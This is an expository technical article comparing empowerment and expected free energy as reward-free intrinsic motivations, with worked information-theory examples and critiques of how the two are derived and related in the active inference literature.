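# Empowerment and expected free energy as intrinsic motivations

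## What do empowerment and expected free energy ask an agent to do?

Empowerment and expected free energy are two mathematical rules for choosing actions when nobody supplies a reward. Researchers call such rules intrinsic motivations. An animal, robot or simulated agent following either rule evaluates its options using only its own model of how it interacts with its surroundings. Computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire introduced empowerment in 2005. Expected free energy belongs to active inference, a theory of perception and action that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his coworkers have developed since about 2009. Roughly, an agent that maximises empowerment moves to places where its actions make a large difference to what it will observe. An agent that minimises expected free energy looks for information it lacks and steers towards observations defined as preferred in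 its model.

### The perception-action loop

In both rules, the agent takes an action, A, which changes the state of the world, S. The agent cannot see the state directly, but the state produces an observation, O, which informs the next action. When someone presses a light switch, for example, the press is A, the closed or open circuit is S, and the resulting light or darkness is O. In *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018) draw this perception-action loop as a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which others. They also add a memory that carries the agent's past observations forward.

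Two quantities from Claude Shannon's information theory describe what passes round it. Entropy measures how uncertain a variable X is before anyone looks at it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because the guess "heads" is usually right.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable tells about another. It is the uncertainty about Y minus the uncertainty that remains once X is known:

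I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Suppose the light switch is faulty. "On" lights the lamp nine times in ten, and "off" leaves it dark nine times in ten. If the agent chooses on and off equally often, the lamp is lit half the time, so H(O) is 1 bit. Knowing the switch position reduces the uncertainty to 0.47 bits, so the action carries 0.53 bits of information about the observation.

That number depends on how often the agent chooses each action. An agent that chooses "on" nine times in ten finds the lamp lit 82% of the time, and the mutual information falls to 0.21 bits. For an agent that always chooses "on", it is zero, because knowing an action that never varies doesn't help predict the lamp's state. Shannon's channel capacity doesn't depend on the agent's habits because it is the largest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities can achieve. For the faulty switch, the capacity is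 0.53 bits, which the agent reaches by choosing "on" and "off" equally often.

### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, treated the path from an agent's actions to its later observations as a communication channel and defined empowerment as the capacity of that channel:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A;O)

Here A can be a single action or a sequence of n actions, and O is the observation at the end. Empowerment includes only influence that the agent can perceive. If a patient can make a particular neuron fire but never perceives any result, directly or indirectly, that control adds nothing to the patient's empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon notices it.

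Empowerment measures what an agent could do, so we calculate it by maximising over action probabilities that the agent may have no intention of using. These probabilities serve only to measure the agent's situation, not to predict or guide its behaviour. If someone leaves a lamp on all evening while reading, the mutual information between their actual behaviour and the light is zero, even though they could have switched it off at any moment. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in their introduction *Empowerment*, give the example that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open.

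The channel must also be causal. People who carry umbrellas see more rain than people who don't, but only because a dark sky leads to both. Salge and colleagues therefore compute the capacity from interventions, using what the agent would observe if something outside the loop set its action. Under this calculation, carrying an umbrella has no influence on the weather.

In a deterministic world, each action has one outcome, so H(O|A) is zero and the mutual information equals H(O). This entropy is greatest when all reachable observations are equally likely, so empowerment is the logarithm of their number. For example, suppose an agent on a grid can step north, south, east or west, or stay put. In the open, its five actions lead to five different cells, and its one-step empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves and the agent stays where it is, so only three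 outcomes remain and empowerment drops to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

An agent motivated by empowerment computes the empowerment of each state its available actions lead to and moves to the state with the highest value. On the grid, it leaves the corner. In the 10 × 10 maze that Klyubin and colleagues used as an early test, five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits at the most confined spot, where the agent can reach 11 cells, to 5.52 bits at the best one, where it can reach 46. The agent favors junctions without being told to.

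An agent's empowerment depends heavily on its sensors. In another grid world that Salge and colleagues describe, the agent can push a box. If it perceives only its own position, every cell has the same empowerment. If it can also perceive the box, empowerment is highest in the cells near the box, even though the physics is unchanged, because routes that end in the same place may leave the box in different places. Empowerment also becomes uninformative when the agent can do too much. An agent that looks 100 steps ahead in a 100-cell maze can reach every cell from every other, so all positions score log₂ 100 and the measure gives it no reason to move.

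An agent's empowerment also depends on what it knows. If someone rewires a reliable light switch at random each night, so that "on" means "off" on half of all days, an agent that knows today's wiring has 1 bit of empowerment. An agent that doesn't know the wiring has none, because either position gives light half the time. Even so, Salge and colleagues say explicitly that they did not design empowerment for exploring. It ranks situations once the agent has a model of what its actions do nearby, and it does not penalize poor knowledge of the wider world, which expected free energy was designed to take into account.

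### Free energy: a principle and two quantities

Friston's work uses the words "free energy" in three ways, which are easy to run together.

The free energy principle is a claim about self-organising systems in general. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) ask, "if things exist, what must they do?" They argue that anything that keeps returning to a characteristic set of states, and has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, behaves as if it were inferring what lies outside that boundary. They compare the principle to the principle of least action in physics, which does not tell anyone how to throw a ball, and they accept that the free energy principle, as a mathematical statement, is not falsifiable. Predicting what a particular agent will do also requires a generative model, which is the agent's joint probability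 distribution over hidden states and the observations they cause.

Variational free energy, F, scores beliefs about observations the agent has already made. A belief here is just a probability distribution Q(s) over hidden states. The usual expression is

F = KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s)] − E[log P(o|s)]

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. E is an average, here over the belief Q. The first term penalizes the agent for moving its belief away from its earlier belief, and the second rewards a belief that explains the observation. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) goes through the standard proof that F is never smaller than the surprise of the observation, −log P(o).

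Someone wakes up thinking rain and no rain are equally likely, then sees a wet pavement. In their model, the pavement is wet 90% of the time after rain and 10% of the time without it, so the surprise of seeing it wet is exactly 1 bit. If they keep their belief in rain at 50%, F is 1.74 bits. If they raise it to 90%, which is the answer Bayes' rule gives, F falls to its minimum of 1 bit. Minimising F is therefore a way of doing Bayesian inference, approximately when the exact answer would take too much computation. It gives them a belief about whether it rained, but not a decision about whether to take a coat.

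Expected free energy, G, scores possible courses of action. *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes it from variational free energy, which measures the fit between the model and past observations. Active inference calls a sequence of future actions a policy, π. The agent computes G for each policy and is more likely to follow a policy with a lower score. Because G depends on future observations, the agent averages over those it predicts.

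### The two forms of expected free energy

One standard form of G is built from goals and information:

G(π) = −E[log P(o|C)] − E[KL(Q(s|o,π) ‖ Q(s|π))]

P(o|C) represents the agent's prior preferences as a probability distribution over observations, with more desirable observations given higher probability. Da Costa and colleagues give human body temperature as an example. A person is born "expecting" about 37 °C, does not revise that expectation with experience, and puts on a coat to fulfil it. The other term is the state information gain, or salience, which is how much the agent expects new observations to change its beliefs about hidden states. A traveller who reads the departure board before walking to a platform is seeking state information gain. Both terms have a minus sign, so G is low for a policy that is expected to produce preferred observations, informative ones, or both.

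The other form uses risk and ambiguity:

G(π) = KL[Q(o|π) ‖ P(o|C)] + E[H(P(o|s))]

Risk, the KL term, is the gap between the observations a policy is likely to produce and the preferred ones. A walker who wants to arrive dry but sets out under a black sky without a coat runs a high risk in this sense. Ambiguity is the uncertainty about observations that would remain even if the agent knew the hidden state. Da Costa and colleagues give the example of reducing ambiguity by switching on a light in the dark. With the light on, the agent can tell a chair from a sleeping dog that looked the same in the dark.

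A betting game from *Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the two forms. A slot machine has three arms. Either the left or the right arm is the good one, and the player does not know which. The middle arm pays nothing but shows which side is good. For illustration, let the good arm win 80% of the time and the bad arm 20%, and let the player have preferences of 0.64 for a win, 0.04 for a loss and 0.16 for each of the middle arm's two messages.

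| First move | Expected −log₂ preference | State information gain | Risk | Ambiguity | G (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right arm | 2.64 | 0.28 | 1.64 | 0.72 | 2.37 |
| Middle arm | 2.64 | 1.00 | 1.64 | 0 | 1.64 |

G is the preference column minus the information gain, or equivalently risk plus ambiguity. The preference column is the same for all three arms, so a player who only maximised expected preference would be indifferent between them. A player who minimises G pulls the middle arm first. After that there is nothing more to learn from it, so its G rises to 2.64, while the arm now known to be good has a G of 1.44. The player then switches to that arm to collect the reward.

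Some versions of G also include parameter information gain, called novelty. This is the information gained about Θ, the parameters of the agent's model, which describe how the world works rather than its current state. A person gains this kind of information by pressing an unmarked button on a hotel coffee machine to find out what it does. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) write G with all three terms in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*: preferences, state information gain and parameter information gain.

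Papers differ in how they define G. Some define preferences over hidden states instead of observations, so risk compares predicted states with preferred ones, which generally gives a different value. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024) find four formulations in the literature but no clearly identified root definition from which to derive them. They also point out that papers often use P(o) both for the preferences and for the probability the model actually assigns to an observation, though the two are rarely the same.

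Millidge and colleagues derived what they consider the natural extension of variational free energy into the future and found that it discourages exploration. It differs from G by exactly the expected information gain, so the curiosity of active inference agents does not follow from minimising free energy alone. A later line of work, which *A Message Passing Realization of Expected Free Energy Minimization* (2025) develops into an algorithm, does derive G from a variational free energy, but only by adding to the model "epistemic priors" that favour informative policies. This makes the mathematics tidier, but the preference for information is still an added assumption.

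### Acting without a reward

Biehl and colleagues ask, "Under minimal assumptions, how should an agent act?" Empowerment and expected free energy are two answers to this question. Both rely only on the perception-action loop, without an external reward, which is why the 2018 paper could place them in one framework.

The formula for expected free energy, G, includes a term for preferences, P(o|C), and the formula for empowerment does not. Salge and colleagues note that an agent maximising empowerment will not go to a corner with few options, even if its designer wants it to sit there. With G, the designer can write the corner into the preferences. The preferences can also be minimal. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) simulated an active inference agent that had to find food on a small grid, and gave it equal preferences for every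 state except running out of energy.

The preferences in expected free energy are arguably rewards under another name. Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues (2021), in *Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility*, say that the log preference is analogous to the reward function of reinforcement learning. The usual defence of calling expected free energy intrinsic is that the preferences are part of the agent. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) counts it as a kind of intrinsic motivation because it is built in and not learned. This seems to fit the definition, but the preferences still have to come from someone, or from evolution. Sajid and colleagues also show that without preferences, minimising G becomes maximising information gain, so the agent seeks information but has no further goal.

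## How can one framework hold both motivations?

Biehl and colleagues fit both motivations into one framework by separating active inference into four parts. The version that Friston and his coworkers published in 2015 combines inference about the world from past observations, an approximation that makes the inference tractable, an objective that scores possible actions, and a procedure that uses the scores to select an action. Earlier papers had described expected free energy as being "of the same form" as variational free energy, or as following from it, which suggests that no other objective would fit, but the objective can be replaced once the four parts are separate.

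### Complete posteriors

In this framework, the agent remembers all its past observations and actions. Its generative model has parameters, Θ, for how hidden states produce observations, how actions change hidden states, and what the initial hidden state is. Future actions are inputs to the model, which doesn't describe how the agent chooses them. The agent can vary these inputs to work out what would follow.

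For each sequence of actions, a, the agent computes the joint probability of everything it doesn't know:

q(o, s, θ | a, past)

Here o stands for future observations, s for past and future hidden states, and θ for the parameters. Biehl and colleagues call this distribution a complete posterior. Each action sequence has its own, and together these posteriors contain all the agent's knowledge about the consequences of its actions.

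Suppose a lamp has a reliable switch, but the agent doesn't know whether "up" or "down" turns it on. The wiring is a parameter, whether the lamp is lit is the hidden state, and the light or darkness the agent sees is the observation. Before the agent touches the switch, the complete posterior for "up, then up" gives 50% to the wiring in which "up" turns the lamp on, with light both times, and 50% to the other wiring, with darkness both times. For "up, then down", the two possibilities are light then darkness, and darkness then light. Once the agent has pressed "up" and seen light, the complete posterior for every action sequence gives 100% to the wiring in which "up" turns the lamp on.

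Each complete posterior is a product of two factors. One predicts what will follow from a given state and given parameters, and experience never changes it. The other is the agent's belief about past states and the parameters, which it must update at every step. The exact update sums over all histories of hidden states, of which there are 10²⁰ with 10 states and 20 steps. Variational inference avoids the sum by fitting a simpler distribution to the belief. The fitted version has the same form as the exact one, so the agent can evaluate its actions with either.

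### From beliefs to actions

In this framework, an intrinsic motivation is a function that takes the set of complete posteriors and one action sequence and returns a number. It takes the whole set because some motivations, including empowerment, compare what would happen under different later actions.

Biehl and colleagues describe this as a necessary but not sufficient condition for an intrinsic motivation, and it is a broad one. If a designer wrote down a list of desirable observations, the expected log preference for them would also be a function of the complete posteriors, so the definition isn't enough to decide whether preferences count as intrinsic. Biehl and colleagues separately decide to treat the risk term of expected free energy as extrinsic. They set it aside, noting that one could add it to any of the other motivations.

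A softmax then turns the numbers into probabilities:

p(a) ∝ exp(γ × value of a)

The constant γ controls how strictly the agent follows the scores. If one sequence scores 1 and the only alternative scores 0, the agent picks the better one 73% of the time when γ is 1 and 99% of the time when γ is 5. The agent then carries out the first action of the chosen sequence, observes the result and starts again.

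The parts are not completely independent. In Thompson sampling, another way of choosing actions, the agent draws one possible world from its beliefs and acts as if that world were real. Thompson sampling doesn't work with a motivation that values learning the parameters, because the agent has already assumed that it knows them.

### Four motivations in the same notation

In the table, O and S are the observations and hidden states while the agent carries out the sequence a. A′ is the actions it could take afterwards, and O′ is the observation at the end of those actions. Higher values are better, so expected free energy appears with its sign reversed. The last column gives the value of pressing the switch when its wiring is unknown. In most rows the agent presses it twice, but for empowerment it presses once and could then press again.

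| Motivation | Value of action sequence a | Unknown switch (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected free energy, without preferences | −H(O ∣ S) + I(O;Θ ∣ a) | 1 |
| Empowerment | max over p(a′) of I(A′;O′ ∣ a) | 0 |
| Predictive information | I(O early;O late ∣ a) | 1 |
| Knowledge seeking | I(O;Θ ∣ a) | 1 |

An agent that maximises predictive information looks for observations that vary but that earlier ones help to predict. In the lamp example, the first observation is uncertain and determines the second, so the predictive information is 1 bit. A knowledge-seeking agent, the framework's version of a curious one, maximises how much it will learn about the parameters from its observations.

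The knowledge-seeking formula is identical to the second term of expected free energy, called parameter information gain or novelty. Friston's group had applied that term only to the parameters linking states to observations, and Biehl and colleagues extend it to all of Θ. Furutanpey and Dustdar build an agent around the novelty term alone, so it is in effect a knowledge seeker. The match depends on how novelty is defined. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, count only what observations reveal about the parameters once the hidden states are given. On that definition the unknown switch has zero novelty, because once the agent knows whether the lamp is lit, seeing it reveals nothing more about the switch.

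Setting the risk term aside removes part of the state information gain as well as the preferences. The state information gain is H(O) − H(O|S), and risk includes the entropy of the predicted observations, H(O), with a minus sign. Without risk, only −H(O|S) is left, which is highest whenever the hidden state fully determines the observation. An agent then scores the same for looking at a blank wall as for reading a departure board. If the agent keeps the risk term but prefers all observations equally, H(O) stays in the formula and reading the board scores higher.

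Active inference papers usually add up the values for single time steps instead of scoring the whole sequence at once. For two presses of the unknown switch, the sum is 2 bits even though there is only 1 bit to learn, because either observation alone would reveal the wiring.

### Timing and conditioning

Expected free energy scores an action sequence by what the agent will observe while carrying it out, whereas empowerment scores it by the channel from actions to observations that will be available afterwards. To use empowerment, the agent therefore has to predict past the end of the sequence.

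Picking up a key can have a different value under each motivation. If the agent knows exactly what it will observe when it picks up the key, the action brings no information, so its value is zero under expected free energy without preferences. A longer sequence of actions that ends with opening a door onto an unknown room would have a higher value. Empowerment can rise as soon as the agent picks up the key, because the agent could then open doors, even if it never opens them and already knows what is behind them.

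The empowerment formula conditions on the actions a, but not on what the agent will observe while taking them, so it adds nothing for what the agent learns along the way. Biehl and colleagues don't mention this consequence, but it follows from their equations. After one press of the unknown switch, the agent would know how the switch is wired and have 1 bit of empowerment. But the formula averages over both wirings before measuring the channel's capacity, so it gives zero, the same value as for the switch that someone rewires each night.

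One could instead compute empowerment separately for each observation the agent might make and average the results. This gives 1 bit for the switch, and it can never give less than the original formula. The choice of formula affects which switch an agent prefers. Given this switch and the faulty one, which has a known capacity of 0.53 bits, an agent using the original formula goes to the faulty one. It may still discover the wiring by accident, because it updates its beliefs after every action, but the original formula gives that discovery no value in advance.

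Scoring fixed sequences causes a related problem for expected free energy. Suppose an action leads at random to one of two places, and each place requires a different next move to reach the goal. Every fixed sequence fails half the time, so the first action looks poor, even though an agent that chooses its next move after seeing where it has arrived can always succeed. Nuijten and colleagues avoid this by computing action probabilities that depend on the state the agent reaches. In their maze with random transitions, a standard planner visited an informative cue in 66% of runs, while the planner that could react visited it in every run.

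### Beliefs and actions from one minimisation

Active inference is supposed to produce beliefs and actions through a single process of variational inference. Biehl and colleagues tried to find a generative model for which ordinary variational inference would yield the 2015 scheme. They found none in the literature and could not construct one. This does not prove that none exists, but their closest attempt shows where the difficulty is.

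In the model described so far, future actions do not depend on the past, so no observation could change the agent's beliefs about what it will do. Biehl and colleagues therefore build the softmax into the model, using scores computed from exact Bayesian beliefs. The variational free energy of this larger model is a sum of two parts:

F(φ) + KL[r(a) ‖ softmax of the exact scores]

Here φ describes the agent's approximate beliefs about the world, and r(a) is the distribution from which it draws its actions. The paper calls these beliefs "mere ornament" because the agent can minimise the two parts separately, so the beliefs it works out in the first have no effect on the actions in the second.

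The 2015 scheme replaces the exact scores with scores computed from φ, so beliefs now affect actions and the minimisation no longer splits in two. But φ then appears both in the approximate beliefs and in the model they are supposed to approximate. Adjusting the approximation therefore also changes the target, which stays fixed in ordinary variational inference, so the quantity being minimised is strictly speaking no longer a variational free energy.

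How much this changes the result depends on r(a). If r(a) can take any shape, it can match the softmax exactly for any φ, so the KL term falls to zero and the agent reaches the same beliefs and actions as if it had first inferred and then chosen. But the full 2015 scheme also infers γ and approximates it as independent of the action. The KL term then usually can't reach zero, and the agent's beliefs about the world can shift to make it smaller.

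For exchanging the objective, this complication makes no difference. The scores inside the softmax can come from any row of the table.

### Does the free energy principle require expected free energy?

Friston's usual argument is by contradiction. According to the free energy principle, an organism changes so as to minimise free energy, including in whatever determines its policies. If it did not expect to choose policies that lead to low free energy, it would choose other policies and so would not minimise free energy. The only consistent belief is therefore that it will choose policies that lead to low free energy.

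Expected free energy can also be derived from physics. In *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), Friston derives it as an upper bound on the surprise of a system's future state. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) traces its form to the path integral formulation of the free energy principle, which deals with whole trajectories.

Millidge and colleagues object that the argument by contradiction needs a single, well-defined free energy of the future, and that there is more than one candidate. They derive one that is an upper bound on the expected surprise of future observations, measured against the agent's preferences, just as variational free energy is an upper bound on the surprise of present observations. Expected free energy normally lies below that expected surprise, so minimising it can widen the gap between the two. Friston's bound concerns a different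 quantity, so the two results are compatible. Millidge and colleagues say the physical argument moves the problem elsewhere, because one then has to explain why an agent should minimise the physical free energy from which the derivation starts.

The candidate lacks G's reward for information. In the betting game with three arms, it comes to 2.64 bits for every arm, so a player who minimises it has no reason to begin with the informative middle arm.

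They propose a replacement, the free energy of the expected future, which measures the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the one it prefers. It has the same information gain term as G, and they describe it as a relatively straightforward substitute. But it favours ambiguous observations, which G avoids. In the betting game it equals G minus ambiguity, or 1.64 bits for all three arms, so the player is again indifferent. The exact tie comes from the preferences chosen for the example, but the example shows that the substitute can lead to different decisions than G.

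Kenny (2026), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, separates active inference from the free energy principle, a general principle that "does not commit to a precise definition" of the objective. Kenny finds that the usual derivation of expected free energy, G, relies on two approximations. One assumes that future observations will not change beliefs about hidden states. The other builds the model's joint distribution from the agent's approximate beliefs and its preferences. Together, they make states and observations independent. The information gain then has to be zero, which contradicts its role as the term that is supposed to make the agent curious.

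Without these approximations, Kenny obtains a different G, equal to the divergence between the agent's predicted hidden states and the preferred hidden states in its model, plus the entropy of the predicted observations. Kenny proposes minimising only the divergence. Standard variational methods can then update beliefs about both past and future, with a guarantee, which expected free energy lacks, that no update increases the objective. Kenny leaves experiments to determine whether dropping the entropy term is useful in practice.

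By contrast, Nuijten and colleagues defend deriving expected free energy (G) from epistemic priors. Their derivation also yields a cost for changing beliefs. The three priors favour action sequences that leave many future states open, states that produce unambiguous observations, and observations that reveal the parameters. In a T-shaped maze where a cue shows which arm holds the reward, agents without these priors never visited the cue.

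The authors acknowledge that they constructed the priors to produce G. The priors also depend on the beliefs that the agent is still computing, so the agent has to find beliefs consistent with the priors those beliefs generate. This resembles what Biehl and colleagues found in the 2015 scheme, where the beliefs being fitted also help to define the model.

On this evidence, the free energy principle allows expected free energy (G) as an objective but does not require it. Nuijten and colleagues show that G is compatible with variational inference given suitable priors, and the softmax in Biehl and colleagues' model makes any other score compatible too. The physical derivations might still single out G for systems that meet their assumptions, but someone designing an agent has to choose an objective. Millidge and colleagues welcome this freedom and cite Biehl and colleagues as an example of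 its use.

### Limits and costs

Biehl and colleagues show that the four motivations can use the same beliefs and the same method of choosing actions. They ran no simulations and didn't compare how the resulting agents behave or how well each motivation scales.

The framework is likely to require a great deal of computation. Variational inference removes the sum over histories, but the work in each round of a common fitting algorithm still grows with the square of the time elapsed, and the approximation tends to understate uncertainty by ignoring unlikely possibilities. Planning is even harder because the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. An agent with five actions that plans 10 steps ahead has almost 10 million sequences to score.

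In Nuijten and colleagues' first maze, which has five locations, planning four steps ahead takes 180,256 parameters. They split the calculation into one factor per time step, so that the number of parameters grows in proportion to the horizon, and could then plan 20 steps ahead in a larger grid world. They developed this method for expected free energy. An agent using the framework's empowerment formula would also have to find the best probabilities for its later actions, separately for each sequence it scores.

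## Is empowerment a special case of active inference?

Biehl and colleagues list expected free energy and empowerment as alternatives. In the appendix to *Sophisticated Inference*, Friston and colleagues instead write that "empowerment is a special case of active inference, when we can ignore risk". If so, an active inference agent that can ignore risk would act like one that maximises empowerment. Their derivation arrives at a mutual information between what the agent does and what happens, but it relies on a condition that expected free energy, G, doesn't generally meet.

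### The derivation

G scores one policy at a time. The generalised free energy scores the agent's whole distribution over policies:

F = average G − H(Π)

H(Π) is the policy entropy, which measures the uncertainty about which policy the agent will follow. It rewards the agent for spreading its choices. If four policies have the same G, an agent that follows each a quarter of the time has an F 2 bits lower than an agent that always follows one of them. If their G values differ, F is lowest when the policy probabilities are a softmax of −G.

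The appendix measures risk over final hidden states and gives ambiguity a weight, β:

G(π, β) = risk + β × ambiguity

With β = 1, this is ordinary expected free energy. For the derivation, Friston and colleagues choose β so that

β × H(O|S) = H(Π|S)

H(O|S) is the ambiguity, averaged over policies. H(Π|S) is the uncertainty about which policy the agent followed, given only the final state. The condition comes from their analysis of steady states, in which the final state no longer depends on where the system started. If a simple physical system follows a single path, we can infer the path from the end point, so β is zero. For mice and people, β is positive because knowing where they are isn't enough to tell how they got there.

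Under this condition, H(Π|S) can replace the weighted ambiguity:

F = average risk + H(Π|S) − H(Π) = average risk − I(Π;S)

The appendix calls I(Π;S), the mutual information between policies and final states, empowerment. If every policy is equally risky, minimising F maximises I(Π;S).

### A case where the claim works

Suppose four doors lead to four different rooms, the agent can see which room it is in, and it prefers to be in each room a quarter of the time. Each door has a risk of 2 bits because it leads to one room for certain. If the agent always uses the same door, I(Π;S) is zero and F is 2 bits. If it uses all four equally often, I(Π;S) rises to 2 bits and F falls to zero.

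Two bits is also the capacity of the channel from doors to rooms. This follows from the standard result that input probabilities achieve a channel's capacity if every input's outcome distribution diverges equally from the average outcome distribution. Equally risky policies meet this condition when their average outcome distribution matches the agent's preferences.

Even here, F rewards an agent for using all four doors, whereas empowerment rewards it for standing where there are four doors, whichever one it then uses. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, call these actual and potential empowerment respectively. Their group includes Friston and Daniel Polani, one of the inventors of empowerment. In their example, a footballer with the ball has high potential empowerment over where it goes next. When the goal is open, the player's wish to score leaves one option,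 so their actual empowerment is smaller. The 2005 definition of empowerment is of potential empowerment.

The appendix also counts control over hidden states, while the original definition counts only effects that the agent can perceive.

### Four dead buttons

Now suppose the agent has four buttons that do nothing. It presses each a quarter of the time, and a lamp stays lit whichever one it presses. The policy entropy is 2 bits, and the ambiguity is zero because a lit lamp always looks lit. Empowerment is also zero, because the agent's choice makes no difference to what it sees.

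I(Π;S) is correctly zero. The lit lamp doesn't reveal which button the agent pressed, so H(Π|S) is 2 bits and 2 − 2 = 0. But the condition on β has no solution, because the ambiguity is zero and β times zero can't equal 2. If the agent's sensor misread the lamp one time in ten, the ambiguity would be 0.47 bits and β would have to be about 4.3.

Ordinary active inference keeps β at 1. Without risk, F is then ambiguity minus policy entropy, which is −2 bits for both the dead buttons and the four doors. The agent would have no reason to prefer the doors, even though the buttons do nothing.

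The appendix then describes maximising empowerment as maximising policy entropy while minimising ambiguity. (The preprint's equation has the opposite sign on ambiguity, but the accompanying text makes the meaning clear.) With β at 1, this description gives the dead buttons 2 bits of empowerment. The correct calculation subtracts the uncertainty about which policy the agent followed, which ambiguity doesn't measure.

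### Constrained entropy maximisation

Alex Kiefer's broader argument in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* also covers maximum occupancy, which motivates an agent to keep its future actions and states as varied as possible. Kiefer starts from the physicist E. T. Jaynes's principle of choosing the highest-entropy probability distribution that fits what is known, and argues that each motivation maximises an entropy under some constraint.

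Empowerment maximises H(O) − H(O|A), so it favours observations that vary as much as possible while remaining under the agent's control. Expected free energy, G, can be written as an "energy" minus the entropy of the predicted hidden states. The energy is low when the states and observations are probable under the agent's model, which includes its preferences. An agent that minimises G therefore favours varied states as far as its preferences and the clarity of its observations allow.

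Kiefer argues that maximum occupancy has a hidden constraint. In simulations, a dead agent has no more actions to choose from, so death has zero entropy and the agent avoids it. In reality, a body decays after death and the entropy of the whole system rises, so an agent that maximized only entropy should favor death. The simulated agent avoids death only because the model separates its actions from the rest of the world. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, who work on maximum occupancy, likewise describe survival as an explicit goal in active inference and an implicit one in maximum occupancy.

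The resemblance is real but loose. The three motivations use the entropy of different things and constrain it in different ways, and an agent's behaviour depends on those details. Kiefer also expects preferences to make active inference agents behave quite differently from empowered ones, because committing to a goal means giving up other options.

Kiefer's more specific argument rewrites empowerment as a kind of free energy. It starts with this equation for the mutual information between policies and the final observation:

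I(π;o) = H(π) − H(o|π)

The equation appears in Kiefer's preprint and in the version published in the journal *Entropy*. It combines one term from each of two correct formulas for mutual information, H(π) − H(π|o) and H(o) − H(o|π). For the dead buttons it gives 2 − 0 = 2 bits, although the mutual information is zero.

The equation is correct only when policies and observations have the same entropy. The faulty light switch from the first section meets this requirement if the agent chooses "on" and "off" equally often, and the equation correctly gives 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If the agent chooses "on" nine times in ten, the equation gives zero, but the true value is 0.21 bits. The equation can also give a negative number, although mutual information is never negative. For example, it gives −1 bit for an agent whose only policy leads to a fair coin toss.

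Kiefer's derivation ends with ambiguity minus I(π;s), which the agent is supposed to minimise. For the dead buttons, this quantity is zero but the expression at the start of the derivation is −2, so the steps between them can't all be equalities. Kiefer also calls I(π;s) "state information gain", but in G that term refers to what observations, rather than policies, reveal about hidden states.

Kiefer suggests that maximum occupancy approximates empowerment if one adds a penalty for unpredictable state changes. The dead buttons are a counterexample to this too. They have 2 bits of action entropy and perfectly predictable results, so the agent would value them as highly as the four doors.

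### Two ways to remove preferences

Expected free energy (G) "without preferences" can mean two things. In Kiefer's sense, the agent prefers all observations equally, and minimising G maximises state information gain. In Biehl and colleagues' formula, G has no risk term, and minimising it only minimises ambiguity if there are no parameters left to learn.

The claim in *Sophisticated Inference* applies when the risk term is missing. If all policies are equally risky, G can rank them only by ambiguity, but equal preferences over observations don't make policies equally risky. For example, if four observations are possible and equally preferred, a policy that is certain to produce one of them has a risk of 2 bits, while a policy that is equally likely to produce any of the four has zero risk.

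Four simple situations show that neither version of G is empowerment. In the first, the hidden state is which of two platforms the train will use, and both are equally likely beforehand. All values are in bits.

| Situation | State information gain | Ambiguity | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a departure board | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Looking at a blank wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Watching a screen flicker at random | 0 | 1 | 0 |
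| Using a light switch that works | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An agent with equal preferences reads the board. An agent without the risk term avoids the flickering screen but is indifferent between the board, the wall and the switch. Only the agent that maximises empowerment has a reason to choose the switch.

### Information that counts against control

The chain rule for mutual information gives an exact relation between control and information gain. The derivation below is elementary and is not a published result about the two motivations.

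Suppose the action A affects the observation O only through the hidden state S that produces it. Once S is known, A tells nothing more about O. The information that A and S together give about O is therefore just I(S;O). The chain rule splits the same information into what A gives alone and what S adds once A is known:

I(S;O) = I(A;O) + I(S;O|A)

Rearranging gives

I(A;O) = I(S;O) − I(S;O|A)

The left side is the mutual information that empowerment maximises over action probabilities. The subtracted term is the state information gain averaged over actions. So for a given I(S;O), the agent has less control when more of that information comes from sources other than its choice of action.

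If an agent sets a reliable light switch to "on" or "off" equally often, the lamp's state has 1 bit of entropy. The agent's control is that 1 bit minus what it still learns by looking at the lamp. It already knows the state from its own action, so it learns nothing by looking and has 1 bit of control. With the faulty switch, the agent learns 0.47 bits by looking, which leaves 0.53 bits of control. If someone rewires the switch at random every night, the agent learns the full 1 bit by looking and has no control. The same is true of the departure board.

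Kiefer argues that active inference agents choose actions that make states informative about observations, and that they therefore also maximise the mutual information between actions and observations. This doesn't follow, because the state can be informative for reasons unrelated to the agent's choice. In fact, another result in the *Sophisticated Inference* appendix associates a low average G with a high I(S;O|Π). This is the term that the identity subtracts, with policies in place of actions.

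Information gain and control aren't opposites, though, because I(S;O) can vary too. In a room with both a working switch and a departure board, the agent can have 1 bit of information gain and 1 bit of control. It learns more than it would in a room with only the switch, and has just as much control.

Clear observations also help an agent to exercise control. By the same chain rule,

I(A;O) = I(A;S) − I(A;S|O)

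The last term measures how much of the agent's influence on the hidden state is missing from its observations. If observations fully reveal the state, this term is zero and the agent can perceive all its influence. Low ambiguity isn't enough to make it zero, as the blank wall example shows.

### A wider family

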